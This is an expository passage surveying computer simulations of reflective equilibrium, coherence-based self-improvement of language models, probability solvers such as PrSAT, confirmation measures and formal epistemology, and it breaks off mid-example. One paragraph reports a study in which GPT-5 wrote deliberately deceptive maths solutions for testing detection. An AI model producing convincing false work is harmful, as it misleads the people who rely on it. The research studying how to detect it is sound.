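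Like Catherine Elgin, Baumberger and Brun defend the intermediate view that people need not have gone through the steps, but someone must be able to reconstruct how they could have done so. Baumberger and Brun's reason is that people often cannot tell directly whether a position strikes the right balance, because they work out the balance as they go. This reason doesn't apply to the model, where Z is known from the start and a program can compare all states directly.

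Such a comparison is easy for seven pairs of sentences, but each further pair triples the number of possible sets of commitments, and for 20 pairs there are about 3.5 billion. Each revision in the model requires searching all of them, which no person could do. Beisbart and colleagues suggest letting the agent change at most one commitment at a time, which is closer to how Goodman described the method. People could then follow the rules, but there would be more positions where the agent could get stuck.

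## Whether simulated reflective equilibrium leads to agreement or truth

Philosophers have long raised two objections to reflective equilibrium (RE). The first, divergence, is that careful people who follow the method may reach different equilibria. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, traces this worry to Peter Singer's 1974 reply to Rawls. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath also raised it in 2010, arguing that RE is too weak to justify a view if people can apply it flawlessly and still disagree radically. The second, false coherence, is that beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be wrong, as in a well-worked-out conspiracy theory. Impossibility theorems about coherence and probability give this objection some formal support.

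Divergence is easy to study on a computer because a program can run many agents and compare their final positions. It is harder to study false coherence, since checking whether the agents found the right answers requires already knowing them.

### Agents who judge one case at a time

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built an agent-based model, a simulation in which many simple agents follow stated instructions. Each case in the model is a string of five yes-or-no answers. For example, the cases might be stories about whether Emma knows that she has a diamond in her pocket, with answers recording details such as whether a thief tried to steal it and whether he succeeded. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, and it covers every case whose share of answers differing from the central case is no larger than the tolerance. If cases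 had four answers instead of five, a rule with centre YYYY and tolerance 0.25 would cover YYYY and the four cases that differ from it in one answer.

Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept them, or that she should reject them. She takes the cases one by one and follows her rule wherever she has no intuition. When her rule and an intuition conflict, she has four options:

- Move the centre of the rule so that it gives the intuitive verdict.
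- Widen or narrow the tolerance.
- Suppress the intuition and follow the rule.
- Postpone the case. When it comes up again, she no longer has the intuition, and the rule decides.

An agent never reconsiders a case she has judged, and any change to her rule must be consistent with her earlier verdicts. These constraints guarantee that every agent eventually has a rule that covers exactly the cases she accepts.

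A single conflict can lead two agents who agreed on everything to disagree. Suppose both have the rule with centre YYYN and tolerance 0.25, and both feel that they should accept NYYY, which differs from the centre in two places. One moves the centre to NYYN and the other to YYYY. Each new rule covers five cases, but they share only two, so the agents would now disagree about six of the 16 possible cases.

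With five features there are 32 possible centres and four non-trivial tolerances, so there are 128 possible equilibria. Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated communities of ten agents who did not communicate. Unless the agents had much in common, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. Random choice would produce about 9.7, so the method led to little more agreement than chance.

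A shared starting rule did the most to promote agreement, but agents still diverged. They drifted further apart when more cases came with intuitions, because each conflict gave them another chance to choose differently. Agents who mostly adjusted their tolerance agreed most, since a common centre left them only four possible equilibria. Some of them, however, narrowed the tolerance until they accepted no case at all, not even the central one. Communities did well at reaching a single equilibrium only when their members shared the starting rule, the usual way of handling conflicts, a ranking of the features, the proportion of cases with intuitions, and the order of the cases. Even when agents shared the starting rule and the order of cases, their final rules usually failed a lenient test of overlap, which required equal tolerances and centres that differed in at most two features.

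Two features of the design make agreement harder than necessary. In most runs the program assigned intuitions at random, so the agents had no correct rule to discover. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried a pattern in which agents were inclined to accept a case only if its last answer was yes, and to reject it only if its last answer was no. To their surprise, this helped agents agree only when no more than about a tenth of the cases came with intuitions. This is probably because a tolerance treats all features alike, so no rule in the model can express the pattern. If every case came with such an intuition, the best possible rule would match only 22 of the 32, and agents would have to override the rest in whatever order they met them.

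The other feature is the ban on reopening cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter say that their simplifications favour the method, so real people should do no better. This is plausible if the goal is only to reach an equilibrium. But the ban probably makes agreement harder, because it makes early accidents permanent, whereas Goodman and Rawls let people revise any judgment.

### Pairs of agents in the 2021 model

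Freivogel used the model of Beisbart and colleagues, in which an agent sees all the sentences at once and chance only breaks ties. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments on seven sentences, and two random sets of initial commitments for each. He counted only runs that ended in a full RE state, because he thinks critics cannot fairly blame RE for results that fall short of its own standard. In a full RE state, the score is the highest possible and the commitments are exactly what the theory implies.

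Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full RE state, and 77% of these led to exactly one. In 2,444 pairs, each agent could reach exactly one full RE state, and in 648 of these pairs (27%) that state was the same for both agents.

Freivogel then looked for weaker kinds of agreement. Two sets of commitments are compatible if combining them produces no contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end, which he takes as evidence that RE promotes agreement. But much of this rise may come from agents removing contradictions from their own views, even if their views get no closer to each other. Random commitments often contradict themselves, and an inconsistent set is compatible with nothing, while commitments in a full RE state are always consistent. Freivogel's measure of similarity avoids this problem, and it rose only from 0.46 to 0.57.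 Two agents with an opinion on every sentence who agreed on half of them would score 0.5.

He also tested the objection that "anything goes" under RE. For 30 sets of arguments, he started agents from all 2,186 possible sets of commitments. Typically, about 870 of these starting points led to full RE states, but they led to only 22 different ones, so the method excludes most positions. Yet in all 30 cases, every sentence appeared in some full RE state and its negation in another. RE could therefore justify one person in accepting any given claim and another in denying it.

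Freivogel replies that such differences come from different starting points, and that people who discover them should reconsider, though the model doesn't allow for this. From a single starting point, the end states together covered every sentence and its negation in only 8 of 30,879 cases. This answers the charge that one person can use reflective equilibrium to justify whatever he likes, but not Kelly and McGrath's complaint, which was about people who start from different places.

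The amount of agreement depends on the weights for account (fit between theory and commitments), systematicity and faithfulness to the initial commitments:

| Account, systematicity, faithfulness | Pairs with the same end state | Compatible pairs, start → end | Different end states (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% → 57% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 (main study) | 27% | 7% → 31% | 22 |
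| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5% → 31% | 32 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 13% → 30% | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% → 23% | 55 |

Freivogel attributes agreement between agents to systematicity, because a preference for simple theories with many consequences leaves fewer theories to choose from. The top row supports this explanation. The bottom row is less clear because it combines the lowest weight for systematicity with by far the highest weight for faithfulness, and either could explain why agents don't agree.

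### Rawls's overlapping consensus

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls hoped that citizens with different religions and moral philosophies could all accept one conception of justice, each for their own reasons. He called this an overlapping consensus and assumed that each citizen's wider doctrine would have to support the shared conception. Lohse (2024), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, tests that assumption in a version of the 2021 model where agents change one sentence at a time.

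Lohse's agents consider 17 sentences: four moral doctrines, 12 everyday moral judgments and one political conception of justice. Each doctrine is equally likely to imply, contradict or have no bearing on a given everyday judgment. Agents start with commitments only about everyday judgments. Lohse varied how the doctrines relate to the political conception and ran each of the 70 resulting combinations 1,000 times.

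Agents accepted the conception in 34.7% of the 70,000 runs. They accepted it in 74.5% of runs when all four doctrines implied it, and in none when all four were neutral or all four opposed it. When two doctrines supported it, it made little difference whether the other two were neutral (32.7%) or opposed (37.6%). Relations in which the conception follows from the *falsehood* of a doctrine had the strongest effect, though Lohse could find no real example of one. Agents usually reject more doctrines than they accept, so with three or four such relations they accepted the conception almost every time.

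Lohse says the results seem to verify Rawls's assumption, but the scoring largely guarantees the zero result for neutral doctrines. An agent loses points for account when she accepts a sentence that her theory does not imply. Here she gains nothing in return, because she has no political judgments for the conception to explain. Real citizens do have such judgments, such as that a government may not jail its critics. Lohse recognizes this and proposes adding political judgments to the model, along with rival conceptions of justice, which would presumably make consensus harder.

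Even when all the doctrines supported the consensus, a quarter of agents remained outside it. One reason may be that agents often adopt no doctrine. In 37% of all runs, the final theory consisted only of everyday judgments. Similarly, the agent who began with two beliefs about promises and trolleys ended up with one of them as her whole theory.

### Why the answers differ

In both Baumgaertner and Lassiter's study and Freivogel's, agents with different starting points usually end in different equilibria, and Freivogel expects groups larger than two to do worse than his pairs. Their conclusions differ more than their results do. Baumgaertner and Lassiter conclude that agreement is surprisingly hard to reach, while Freivogel concludes that RE promotes it, partly because he also counts compatible or increasingly similar views as a form of agreement. Lohse uses an even weaker standard, which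 requires only a single shared sentence.

The models also leave different things to chance. An agent in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model has no reason to prefer one response to a conflict over another, so the program gives it a disposition, such as moving the centre 94% of the time and choosing each of the other responses 2% of the time. Agents in the 2021 model pick whatever scores best, and each pair that Freivogel compares has the same arguments and weights. The two agents therefore agree from the start on how much simplicity is worth, which philosophers do not. His figures may overstate how much agreement the method would produce among real people, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter's are probably too low because their agents' intuitions are random.

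These agents do not communicate with one another. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that communication would help, as precedent does in law, where one judge's ruling limits what later judges can decide.

### Four variants of the model

A result from one version of a model may not hold in another. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) compares four variants of the 2021 model over a wide range of weights and starting points. In two variants the score falls with the square of the faults, as in the original, and in the other two it falls in direct proportion to them. Within each pair, the agent in one variant searches all possible theories and commitments at each step, while the agent in the other searches only those close to its current ones.

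Ideally, RE removes contradictions among an agent's initial commitments. The chapter *Consistency* reports that commitments were consistent in 74% to 77% of global optima (the best-scoring states), depending on the variant, with more than 700,000 optima counted for each. These figures include agents whose commitments were consistent from the beginning, so they don't measure how often RE makes inconsistent commitments consistent. But about a quarter of the optima contain contradictory commitments, so a high score does not guarantee even consistency.

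According to the chapter *Summary*, runs usually end in a global optimum if agents search all the options. Agents who search only nearby options do somewhat worse, and their results decline as the number of sentences grows. In every variant, the runs together reach only a low to medium share of the global optima. Cacean's web page about the study, also titled *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, adds that full RE states make up a rather low share of both optima and end points. Freivogel's study of convergence counted only full RE states, and he had chosen the weights to make them common.

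The weights matter so much that Freivogel and Cacean decline to say which variant is best overall. In the variants with proportional scoring, they found "tipping lines", where a small change in the weights produces very different behaviour. Such a line can arise because the proportional formulas settle every conflict between a theory and an initial commitment by comparing only the weights of account and faithfulness. The agent who began with contradictory views about trolleys gave one of them up only because account weighed more. When the two weights are nearly equal, a slight change can switch the agent from keeping all such commitments to giving them all up. With squared penalties, the decision also depends on how many other faults there are, so the change is less abrupt.

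### Language models that make their answers fit together

These simulations cannot show whether reflective equilibrium (RE) leads to truth, because none of their sentences is true or false. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) studies a process whose results can be checked. Language models can sometimes become more accurate without any feedback, by adjusting their answers to fit together. The paper connects this to RE and says that earlier formal models of RE were too simple for practical use and mostly did not include learning.

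Take a list of questions and a set of answers a₁, a₂, …, one for each question. The coherence of the set is

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

where P is the probability that the model gives an answer after seeing the earlier ones. Answers are coherent in this sense if each is easy to predict from the others. Logical consistency matters only so far as the model has learned to expect it. To find coherent answers, a program repeatedly picks a question and has the model answer it again with its current answers to the other questions in view.

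Qiu and colleagues illustrate the definition with sauces. Suppose that 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% never use it, and split evenly between mustard and other sauces on burgers and, independently, between ketchup and other sauces on fries. Mayonnaise is then the least likely choice for each food alone, at 30% against 35% for each alternative. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair, with a probability of 0.3 and a coherence of −1.74, compared with 0.175 and −2.51 for mustard with ketchup.

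This example also shows that the most coherent answers need not be the most accurate, even if the model's probabilities are exactly right. For a person chosen at random, 30% of the answers in the mayonnaise pair are right on average, compared with 35% for mustard with ketchup.

### When coherence improves accuracy

The paper's main theorem is about a mixture of coherence and supervision. Somebody supplies the right answers to N questions drawn at random. A program then looks for the set of answers that does best on those N questions after a penalty for incoherence. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of the result over all the questions is at least

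1 − √( (2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N ),  where G = −2χ* + log₂ e

and χ* is the coherence of the true answers. The guarantee is therefore strong if the model already finds the truth coherent and there are many labelled questions. For example, if χ* is −100, it takes about 1,650 labelled questions to guarantee an accuracy of 50% with 95% confidence. With only a few labels, the formula guarantees nothing.

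The model's probabilities serve as the prior, the expectations with which the search begins. Qiu and colleagues prove that the worst-case guarantee is best when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. They measure closeness by how many extra bits are needed to describe that process's output using the prior's probabilities. They consider a pretrained language model the best available prior because it has learned from the largest sample. This would explain how accuracy can rise without new labels, since the model has in effect seen many labelled examples in its training text. But that last step rests on a conjecture, which they support with only a heuristic argument. They also note that a method with the best worst-case guarantee may still perform worse than other methods on typical problems.

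They consider whether the process might settle on a conspiracy theory and first answer no, because the prior rules out most views that contradict what the model has learned. They then add that the true answers must be more coherent under the prior than an average set of answers drawn from it. Otherwise, the search may end in an equilibrium that is coherent but false.

### What the experiments tested

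The clearest test used a language model with one billion parameters and school mathematics problems. Over 40 rounds, its accuracy on sets of 100 problems rose from 24.9% to 35.6% with the best of four settings and to 27.7% with the worst. On 200 problems outside those sets, it rose from roughly 30% to 40%. The model's developer reports 44.4% on the same benchmark under different conditions, so the procedure may be bringing out an ability the model already had. The researchers also had to sample half of the new answers without showing the model the revised ones, because the procedure was unstable and sometimes collapsed without this change.

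In another experiment, a very small model judged GPT-5's solutions to hard mathematics problems, some honest and some deliberately wrong but convincing. The small model rated the deceptive solutions as more probable when it judged each solution on its own. The method instead compares how probable related solutions are together and separately, and this comparison favoured the honest ones. GPT-5 had written the deceptive solutions on request, and Qiu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would catch deception that arises in other ways.

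Their comparison of priors is weaker evidence about truth because it relies on user votes, and users don't always prefer true answers. They computed the coherence of eight language models' answers to open-ended research questions and compared it with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the answer they prefer.

Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones over 2,048 rounds, in a set-up that Qiu and colleagues describe as lightly cherry-picked. The emotional answers hardly changed, but the scientific ones came to resemble them in style without becoming better explanations. The model eventually described photosynthesis as "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming".

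### Whether ethics can meet the condition

In mathematics, people can check answers, and most of what they write about school problems is correct, so a model trained to predict that text has a prior that favours correct answers. A model trained on what people write about ethics has a prior that favours the moral opinions people express, and whether those opinions are correct is the question at issue. A model trained only on the writings of a slave-owning society might assign a high probability to a defence of slavery.

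Qiu and colleagues reply that such ideologies usually fail because they are incoherent, as slavery conflicted with the idea of universal human rights. But one can remove that conflict either by giving up slavery or by denying that the rights belong to everyone, and many defenders of slavery did the second. Whether a search for coherence would lead to the first or the second depends on the prior.

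One could instead use moral judgments that almost nobody disputes as labels, such as that it is wrong to torture people for fun. This is close to what Rawls did with considered judgments. However, the theorem requires labelled questions drawn at random from all the questions, and undisputed judgments cover only the easy ones. A high score on easy questions does not guarantee accuracy on hard ones such as abortion or the mere addition paradox. If there are moral facts independent of what anyone believes, a model's prior might happen to be close to them, but nobody could confirm this without already knowing the answers.

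Some philosophers hold that there are no such independent facts, and that a moral claim is correct if people would accept it in reflective equilibrium. On that view an equilibrium cannot be coherent but false, so the second objection disappears. The first objection becomes more serious, because if people behave like Freivogel's agents, a claim could be correct for one person and its denial correct for another.

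## Deciding claims about probability and confirmation by computer

Agents in the models of reflective equilibrium either accept a sentence or do not. Formal epistemologists, who study rational belief mathematically, more often work with **credences**, which are degrees of belief represented by probabilities. Someone who is 70% sure it will rain has a credence of 0.7 in rain. Bayesians hold that rational credences obey the laws of probability: none is negative, every logical truth has credence 1, and if A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in each.

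The conditional probability of H given E is P(H|E) = P(H ∧ E) / P(E). On the Bayesian view, someone who learns E and nothing else should adopt P(H|E) as her new credence in H. Evidence E **confirms** a hypothesis H if it makes H more probable, that is, if P(H|E) > P(H). A hypothesis confirmed in this sense may still be very improbable.

### A principle that fails for a pack of cards

The philosopher Carl Hempel proposed in 1945 that if evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, and H entails H\*, then E confirms H\*. This sounds right, since evidence that supports a theory should also support whatever follows from it.

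Now suppose a card is drawn from an ordinary pack. Let E be "the card is black", H "it is the ace of spades" and H\* "it is an ace". H entails H\*. Learning E doubles the probability of H, from 1/52 to 1/26. But it leaves the probability of H\* unchanged, since 4/52 = 2/26, so E does not confirm H\*. If H\* is instead "it is the ace of spades or a red card", E counts heavily against it, lowering its probability from 27/52 to 1/26.

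A program can find such a case without knowing anything about cards. Three propositions can be true or false in eight combinations, and the entailment rules out the two in which H is true and H\* false. Six unknown probabilities remain:

| Probability | E | H | H\* | Cards in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | true | true | true | 1 (ace of spades) |
| p₂ | true | false | true | 1 (ace of clubs) |
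| p₃ | true | false | false | 24 |
| p₄ | false | true | true | 0 |
| p₅ | false | false | true | 2 (red aces) |
| p₆ | false | false | false | 24 |

The unknowns must be at least 0 and add up to 1, and P(E) must be positive. Multiplying out the fractions turns "E confirms H" and "E does not confirm H\*" into:

- p₁ > (p₁ + p₄)(p₁ + p₂ + p₃)
- p₁ + p₂ ≤ (p₁ + p₂ + p₄ + p₅)(p₁ + p₂ + p₃)

If P(E) = 1/2, these conditions reduce to p₁ > p₄ and p₁ + p₂ ≤ p₄ + p₅. Making p₅ large is then enough, and the red aces do this in the example.

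### Tarski's result and PrSAT

Any claim that compares probabilities of finitely many propositions by ordinary arithmetic becomes a set of polynomial conditions in this way. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a mechanical procedure can decide whether such a set has a solution in the real numbers. A polynomial in one unknown can change sign only where it equals zero, and it has finitely many zeros unless it is zero everywhere. These zeros divide the number line into intervals, so a program can test each zero and one point in each interval. With several unknowns, the program eliminates them one at a time until it has divided the space of possible values into finitely many regions where no polynomial changes sign, then tests one point in each region.

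Branden Fitelson, who had entered object theory into Prover9 with Zalta, applied this to epistemology. Fitelson (2008), in *A Decision Procedure for Probability Calculus with Applications*, presented PrSAT, which used a procedure of this kind that already existed in the mathematics program Mathematica. *What is PrSAT?* describes the current version, which runs in a web browser. To test Hempel's principle, a user writes S for H\* and enters a case in which the principle fails:

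```
Pr(H | E) > Pr(H)
Pr(H -> S) = 1
Pr(S | E) <= Pr(S)
```

If the conditions have a solution, PrSAT returns one as a table with an exact probability for each combination of truth values. For example, if A and B are independent and equally probable, and P(A ∧ B) = 1/2, each has probability √2/2, and the program gives the root instead of a decimal. If the conditions have no solution, PrSAT reports that they are unsatisfiable, which means the principle holds for every assignment of probabilities. A reader can check a table by hand but has to trust the solver when it reports that there is no solution.

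The translation can still go wrong. PrSAT has an option that requires every combination to have a positive probability. With this option on, the three lines above have no solution, because the second gives "H and not S" a probability of 0. A careless user could conclude that Hempel's principle is valid.

This procedure always finishes in principle, whereas provers for first-order logic may run forever on an invalid formula. In practice, though, it can take too long. Four propositions have 16 combinations of truth values and ten have 1,024, and in the worst case the running time of the standard elimination method is doubly exponential in the number of unknowns. PrSAT therefore lets users set a time limit, and can also export a problem for other solvers.

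Problems without products of unknowns are easier. One is to decide whether a list of sentences can consistently have given probabilities. Finger and De Bona, in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, study algorithms for this problem, which is NP-complete. Inequalities between sums of probabilities, such as P(A) + P(B) ≤ P(A ∨ B) + P(A ∧ B), can be checked without algebra. Such an inequality holds for every assignment of probabilities exactly when, in each row of the truth table, at least as many sentences are true on the right as on the left. Doty (2023), in *A Sound and Complete Calculus for Probability Inequalities*, gives rules that derive all the valid inequalities of this form, with a proof of this checked in Isabelle.

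### How much does the evidence confirm?

Philosophers who agree on when E confirms H disagree about how to measure the amount. Four of the proposed measures are:

- d = P(H|E) − P(H)
- S = P(H|E) − P(H|¬E)
- r = log [P(H|E) / P(H)]
- l = log [P(E|H) / P(E|¬H)]

The choice matters because some published arguments work only with certain measures. One such argument, by John Earman, defends the Bayesian account against an odd consequence. If someone draws a card and tosses a coin, learning that the card is black confirms that it is a spade, but it also confirms "it is a spade and the coin landed heads", although the coin has nothing to do with the card. Earman replied that the evidence confirms the conjunction less than it confirms "spade" alone. This is true with d, where the amount falls from 1/4 to 1/8, and with l, where the ratio inside the logarithm falls from 3 to 7/3. It is false with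 r, because the card's colour doubles both probabilities.

Another argument concerns Hempel's paradox of the ravens. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a white shoe seems to confirm it. Paul Horwich replied that the shoe does confirm it, but less than a black raven does. His reply assumes that evidence confirms a hypothesis H more if H is more probable given that evidence. S violates this assumption. Suppose H is that a die roll is at least 4. H is certain if the roll is 6, but has a probability of only 3/4 if the roll is at least 3. Yet S is 0.6 for "the roll is 6" and 0.75 for "the roll is at least 3", because S also depends on how probable H would be if the evidence were false.

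Fitelson found in 1999 that seven well-known arguments depend on the measure, and that d was compatible with all of them. Brössel, in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux*, compared nine measures, including these four, and found none that meets all the requirements he took from the literature:

| Requirement | d | S | r | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an irrelevant claim to H lowers its confirmation | yes | yes | no | yes |
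| Evidence that leaves H more probable confirms it more | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Evidence that entails H confirms it to the maximum degree, and evidence that refutes it to the minimum | no | no | no | yes |
| If two hypotheses are almost equally probable given E, E confirms the more informative one more | yes | yes | yes | no |

A solver is well suited to the top two rows, where the answer is "no" if some table of probabilities is a counterexample and "yes" if none is. The logarithms cause no difficulty, because one can compare the ratios inside them. PrSAT's input language cannot express the exact version of the bottom requirement, which is that for every ε there is a suitable δ.

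No measure can meet the last two requirements together. Suppose you see that the card is the ace of spades. This entails both "it is a spade" and "it is black", so by the third requirement both receive the maximum. But "spade" is more informative and equally certain, so by the fourth it should receive more. Brössel concludes that philosophers must either give up one of the arguments or accept more than one concept of confirmation. The second option seems natural here, since how conclusively evidence supports a claim and how much it adds to what we knew are different questions. Vassend (2014), in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, argues for l alone, on the ground that differences between degrees of confirmation should be meaningful, as differences in temperature are. Whether they should be depends on what the measure is for, so we cannot settle it by finding a countermodel.

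### Coherent reports that are less likely to be true

Coherence raises a similar difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes many proposed measures, including the overlap P(A ∧ B) / P(A ∨ B) and the ratio P(A ∧ B) / (P(A) × P(B)). Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects. If two witnesses both name John, the overlap is 1 and the ratio is 10. If both say only that John, Paul or Mary did it, the overlap is still 1, but the ratio falls to about 3.3 because the agreement is less striking.

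Whichever measure one prefers, one would hope that more coherent reports are more likely to be true, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, prove that this fails for every measure that depends only on the probabilities of the propositions reported. In their model several witnesses each report a different proposition. All are equally reliable, and each is influenced only by whether her own proposition is true. Let x be the probability that a witness makes her report if it is false, divided by the probability that she makes it if it is true. Reliability is 1 − x. Let aᵢ be the probability, before anyone reports, that exactly i of the propositions are false. Each false proposition multiplies the probability of hearing these reports by x, so for three witnesses the probability that all the reports are true is

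a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets of three propositions:

| Set | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | All true, reliability 0.9 | All true, reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

With very reliable witnesses, the main danger is a single false report, which is more likely in set A. With less reliable witnesses, two false reports become a serious possibility, and these are much more likely in set B. The denominators differ by 0.5x(x − 0.2)(x − 1), so the order switches at a reliability of 0.8. A measure that ranks A as more coherent therefore has a counterexample with reliable witnesses, and one that ranks B higher has a counterexample with less reliable ones. The two sets have the same prior probability, so their priors cannot explain the result. Bovens and Hartmann think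 the weakest assumption is that any two sets can be ranked by coherence.

Erik Olsson proved a related theorem about two witnesses who say the same thing. He treats their reliability as uncertain, so their agreement can also make us trust them more. For any coherence measure whose value for their agreement varies with the probabilities, he shows how to choose an initial probability of reliability that makes the more coherent case less probable. Unlike Bovens and Hartmann, he lets the prior probability of the reported claim vary. This makes his theorem easier to resist, because a critic can say that holding "other things equal" includes keeping that prior fixed.

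The theorems show that higher coherence does not guarantee higher probability, but the two may still tend to go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all established measures of coherence, most cases of higher coherence were also cases of higher probability. The theorems also concern independent witnesses. One person's moral judgments are hardly independent of each other, so the theorems bear only indirectly on reflective equilibrium.

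A simpler result counts against Laurence BonJour's claim that agreement between independent witnesses can justify belief even if no report is credible by itself. If a report of A, taken alone, leaves the probability of A unchanged, then the witness is as likely to make it if A is false as if A is true. If two such witnesses are independent given A and given not-A, the same holds for their joint testimony, so their agreement also leaves the probability of A unchanged. The question involves only three propositions, so PrSAT can decide it.

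Michael Huemer, who had once argued against BonJour in this way, later replaced the assumptions. He now requires only that one report of A leave its probability unchanged if the other witness does *not* report A. He also replaces the usual condition of independence with the condition that, once one witness has reported A, the other is more likely to report it if A is true than if A is false. He showed that some probability distribution satisfies both conditions and lets agreement support A. But in any such distribution, a single report confirms A even when we don't yet know what the other witness will say, because its effect is an average of the case where the other witness agrees, which raises the probability of A, and the case where the other does not, which leaves it the same.

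### Epistemology in proof assistants

PrSAT does not cover theorems about arbitrarily large sets of possibilities, or about knowledge and belief without numbers. Researchers have proved several of these in Lean and Isabelle. A recent one is Robert Aumann's theorem that people with the same prior probabilities cannot "agree to disagree". Suppose Ann and Bob have different information, and it is common knowledge that her credence in A is q and his is s. Each knows this, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Then q = s. The proof is short:

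1. Ann's information divides the possible states of the world into cells, and she knows only which cell she is in. Bob's information divides them into other cells.
2. Common knowledge means that some set M, containing the actual state, consists entirely of whole cells of Ann's in which her credence is q, and also entirely of whole cells of Bob's in which his credence is s.
3. Averaging over Ann's cells gives P(A|M) = q, and averaging over Bob's gives P(A|M) = s.
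4. They share the same prior P, so q = s.

Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree*, a set of Lean files from 2026, contains proofs of this theorem and a variant, both written by the company's program AxiomProver, and a version of Aumann's theorem that people cleaned up. In *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked what anyone had learned from the formalization, since the need for a common prior had been known for half a century. His challenge is fair if the aim was to discover a hidden assumption, but the files are still useful to someone who wants to change an assumption and see which step of the proof fails.

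*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) uses Lean to prove a central theorem of decision theory: if someone's preferences among lotteries satisfy a few axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries in the same order. *Stalnaker's Epistemic Logic in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) covers Robert Stalnaker's logic of knowledge and belief, in which a person believes something exactly when she does not know that she does not know it.

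Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of belief revision in 1985. *Belief Revision Theory* (Fouillard, Taha and colleagues, 2021) formalizes its operations, also in Isabelle, and proves all the theorems in the original paper. Suppose Emma believes that Tweety is a bird and that all birds fly, and then learns that Tweety does not fly. Under the Levi identity, she first gives up enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply that Tweety flies, and then adds the new information. To decide what to give up, she considers the largest sets of her old beliefs that do not imply that Tweety flies. Here there are two, one containing only "Tweety is a bird" and the other only "all birds fly". A selection function picks the best of these sets, and she keeps the beliefs that all the chosen sets share. If it picks both, she loses both beliefs. The theory does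 not determine which sets are best, so Emma has to decide that from what she knows about birds.

### Priors, and the limits of credences

Bayesian theory similarly leaves the choice of prior credences open. PrSAT accepts any credences that obey the laws of probability, including those of someone who is almost certain that the sun will not rise tomorrow. Suppose two people agree that some evidence is ten times as probable if H is true as if it is false. If their prior credences in H were 0.5 and 0.01, the evidence raises them to about 0.91 and 0.09. They agree that the evidence confirms H, and by the same amount according to measure l, but they still disagree about whether H is probably true.

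Some philosophers add a rule that people without evidence should treat all alternatives as equally probable. Under this rule, the probability that a ball of unknown colour is red is 1/2 if the alternatives are "red" and "not red", but 1/3 if they are "red", "blue" and "green". A solver can work out the consequences of either list, but someone has to choose which one to use.

Philosophers also dispute whether credences represent belief well. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a probability of 0.99 of losing. If such a high credence amounts to belief, a person believes of every ticket that it will lose, and also believes that one will win. The 1985 theory cannot represent these beliefs as consistent, although her credences obey the laws of probability. Those laws also require credence 1 in every logical truth, a standard that users of these tools do not meet. Someone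 who runs PrSAT because she is unsure whether a valid principle of probability holds has a credence below 1 in that principle.

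## Simulating communities of inquirers

Credences describe one person's beliefs, but most people learn from others. It is hard to work out how a group will fare from the rules its members follow, so philosophers simulate groups. The agents in these simulations share opinions or evidence, unlike those in simulations of reflective equilibrium, who worked alone.

The method starts from a claim about inquiry, such as "a group is more likely to find the truth if its members share all their evidence". A philosopher writes rules for how each simulated agent investigates, which others it hears from and how it revises its beliefs. A program then runs the simulation many times and counts how often the group gets the right answer. If groups that share less do better, the claim is false for agents of this kind, much as a countermodel shows that an argument is invalid.

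### Averaging the opinions within reach

The mathematician Ulrich Krause and the philosopher Rainer Hegselmann developed one of the best-known models. In the version that Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence*, analysed, opinions are numbers from 0 to 1, and each agent repeatedly adopts the average of all opinions that are close enough to her own. Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, added a pull towards the truth. If h is the true value, ε the greatest distance at which agents listen to each other, and αᵢ the strength of agent i's pull towards the truth, the rule is:

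xᵢ(t+1) = αᵢ · h + (1 − αᵢ) · (average of all xⱼ(t) with |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε)

The average includes the agent's own opinion. Agents with a positive α are truth seekers, and the others only listen.

Suppose three foresters estimate what share of the trees in a forest are diseased. The true share is 0.8, and ε is 0.25. Ida starts at 0.1, Jon at 0.3 and Kim at 0.6. Only Jon examines trees, which gives him an α of 0.4. At first he and Ida are close enough to listen to each other, and Kim is too far from both. The average of 0.1 and 0.3 is 0.2, so Ida moves to 0.2 and Jon to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. This brings him within reach of Kim:

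| Step | Ida | Jon | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.440 | 0.600 |
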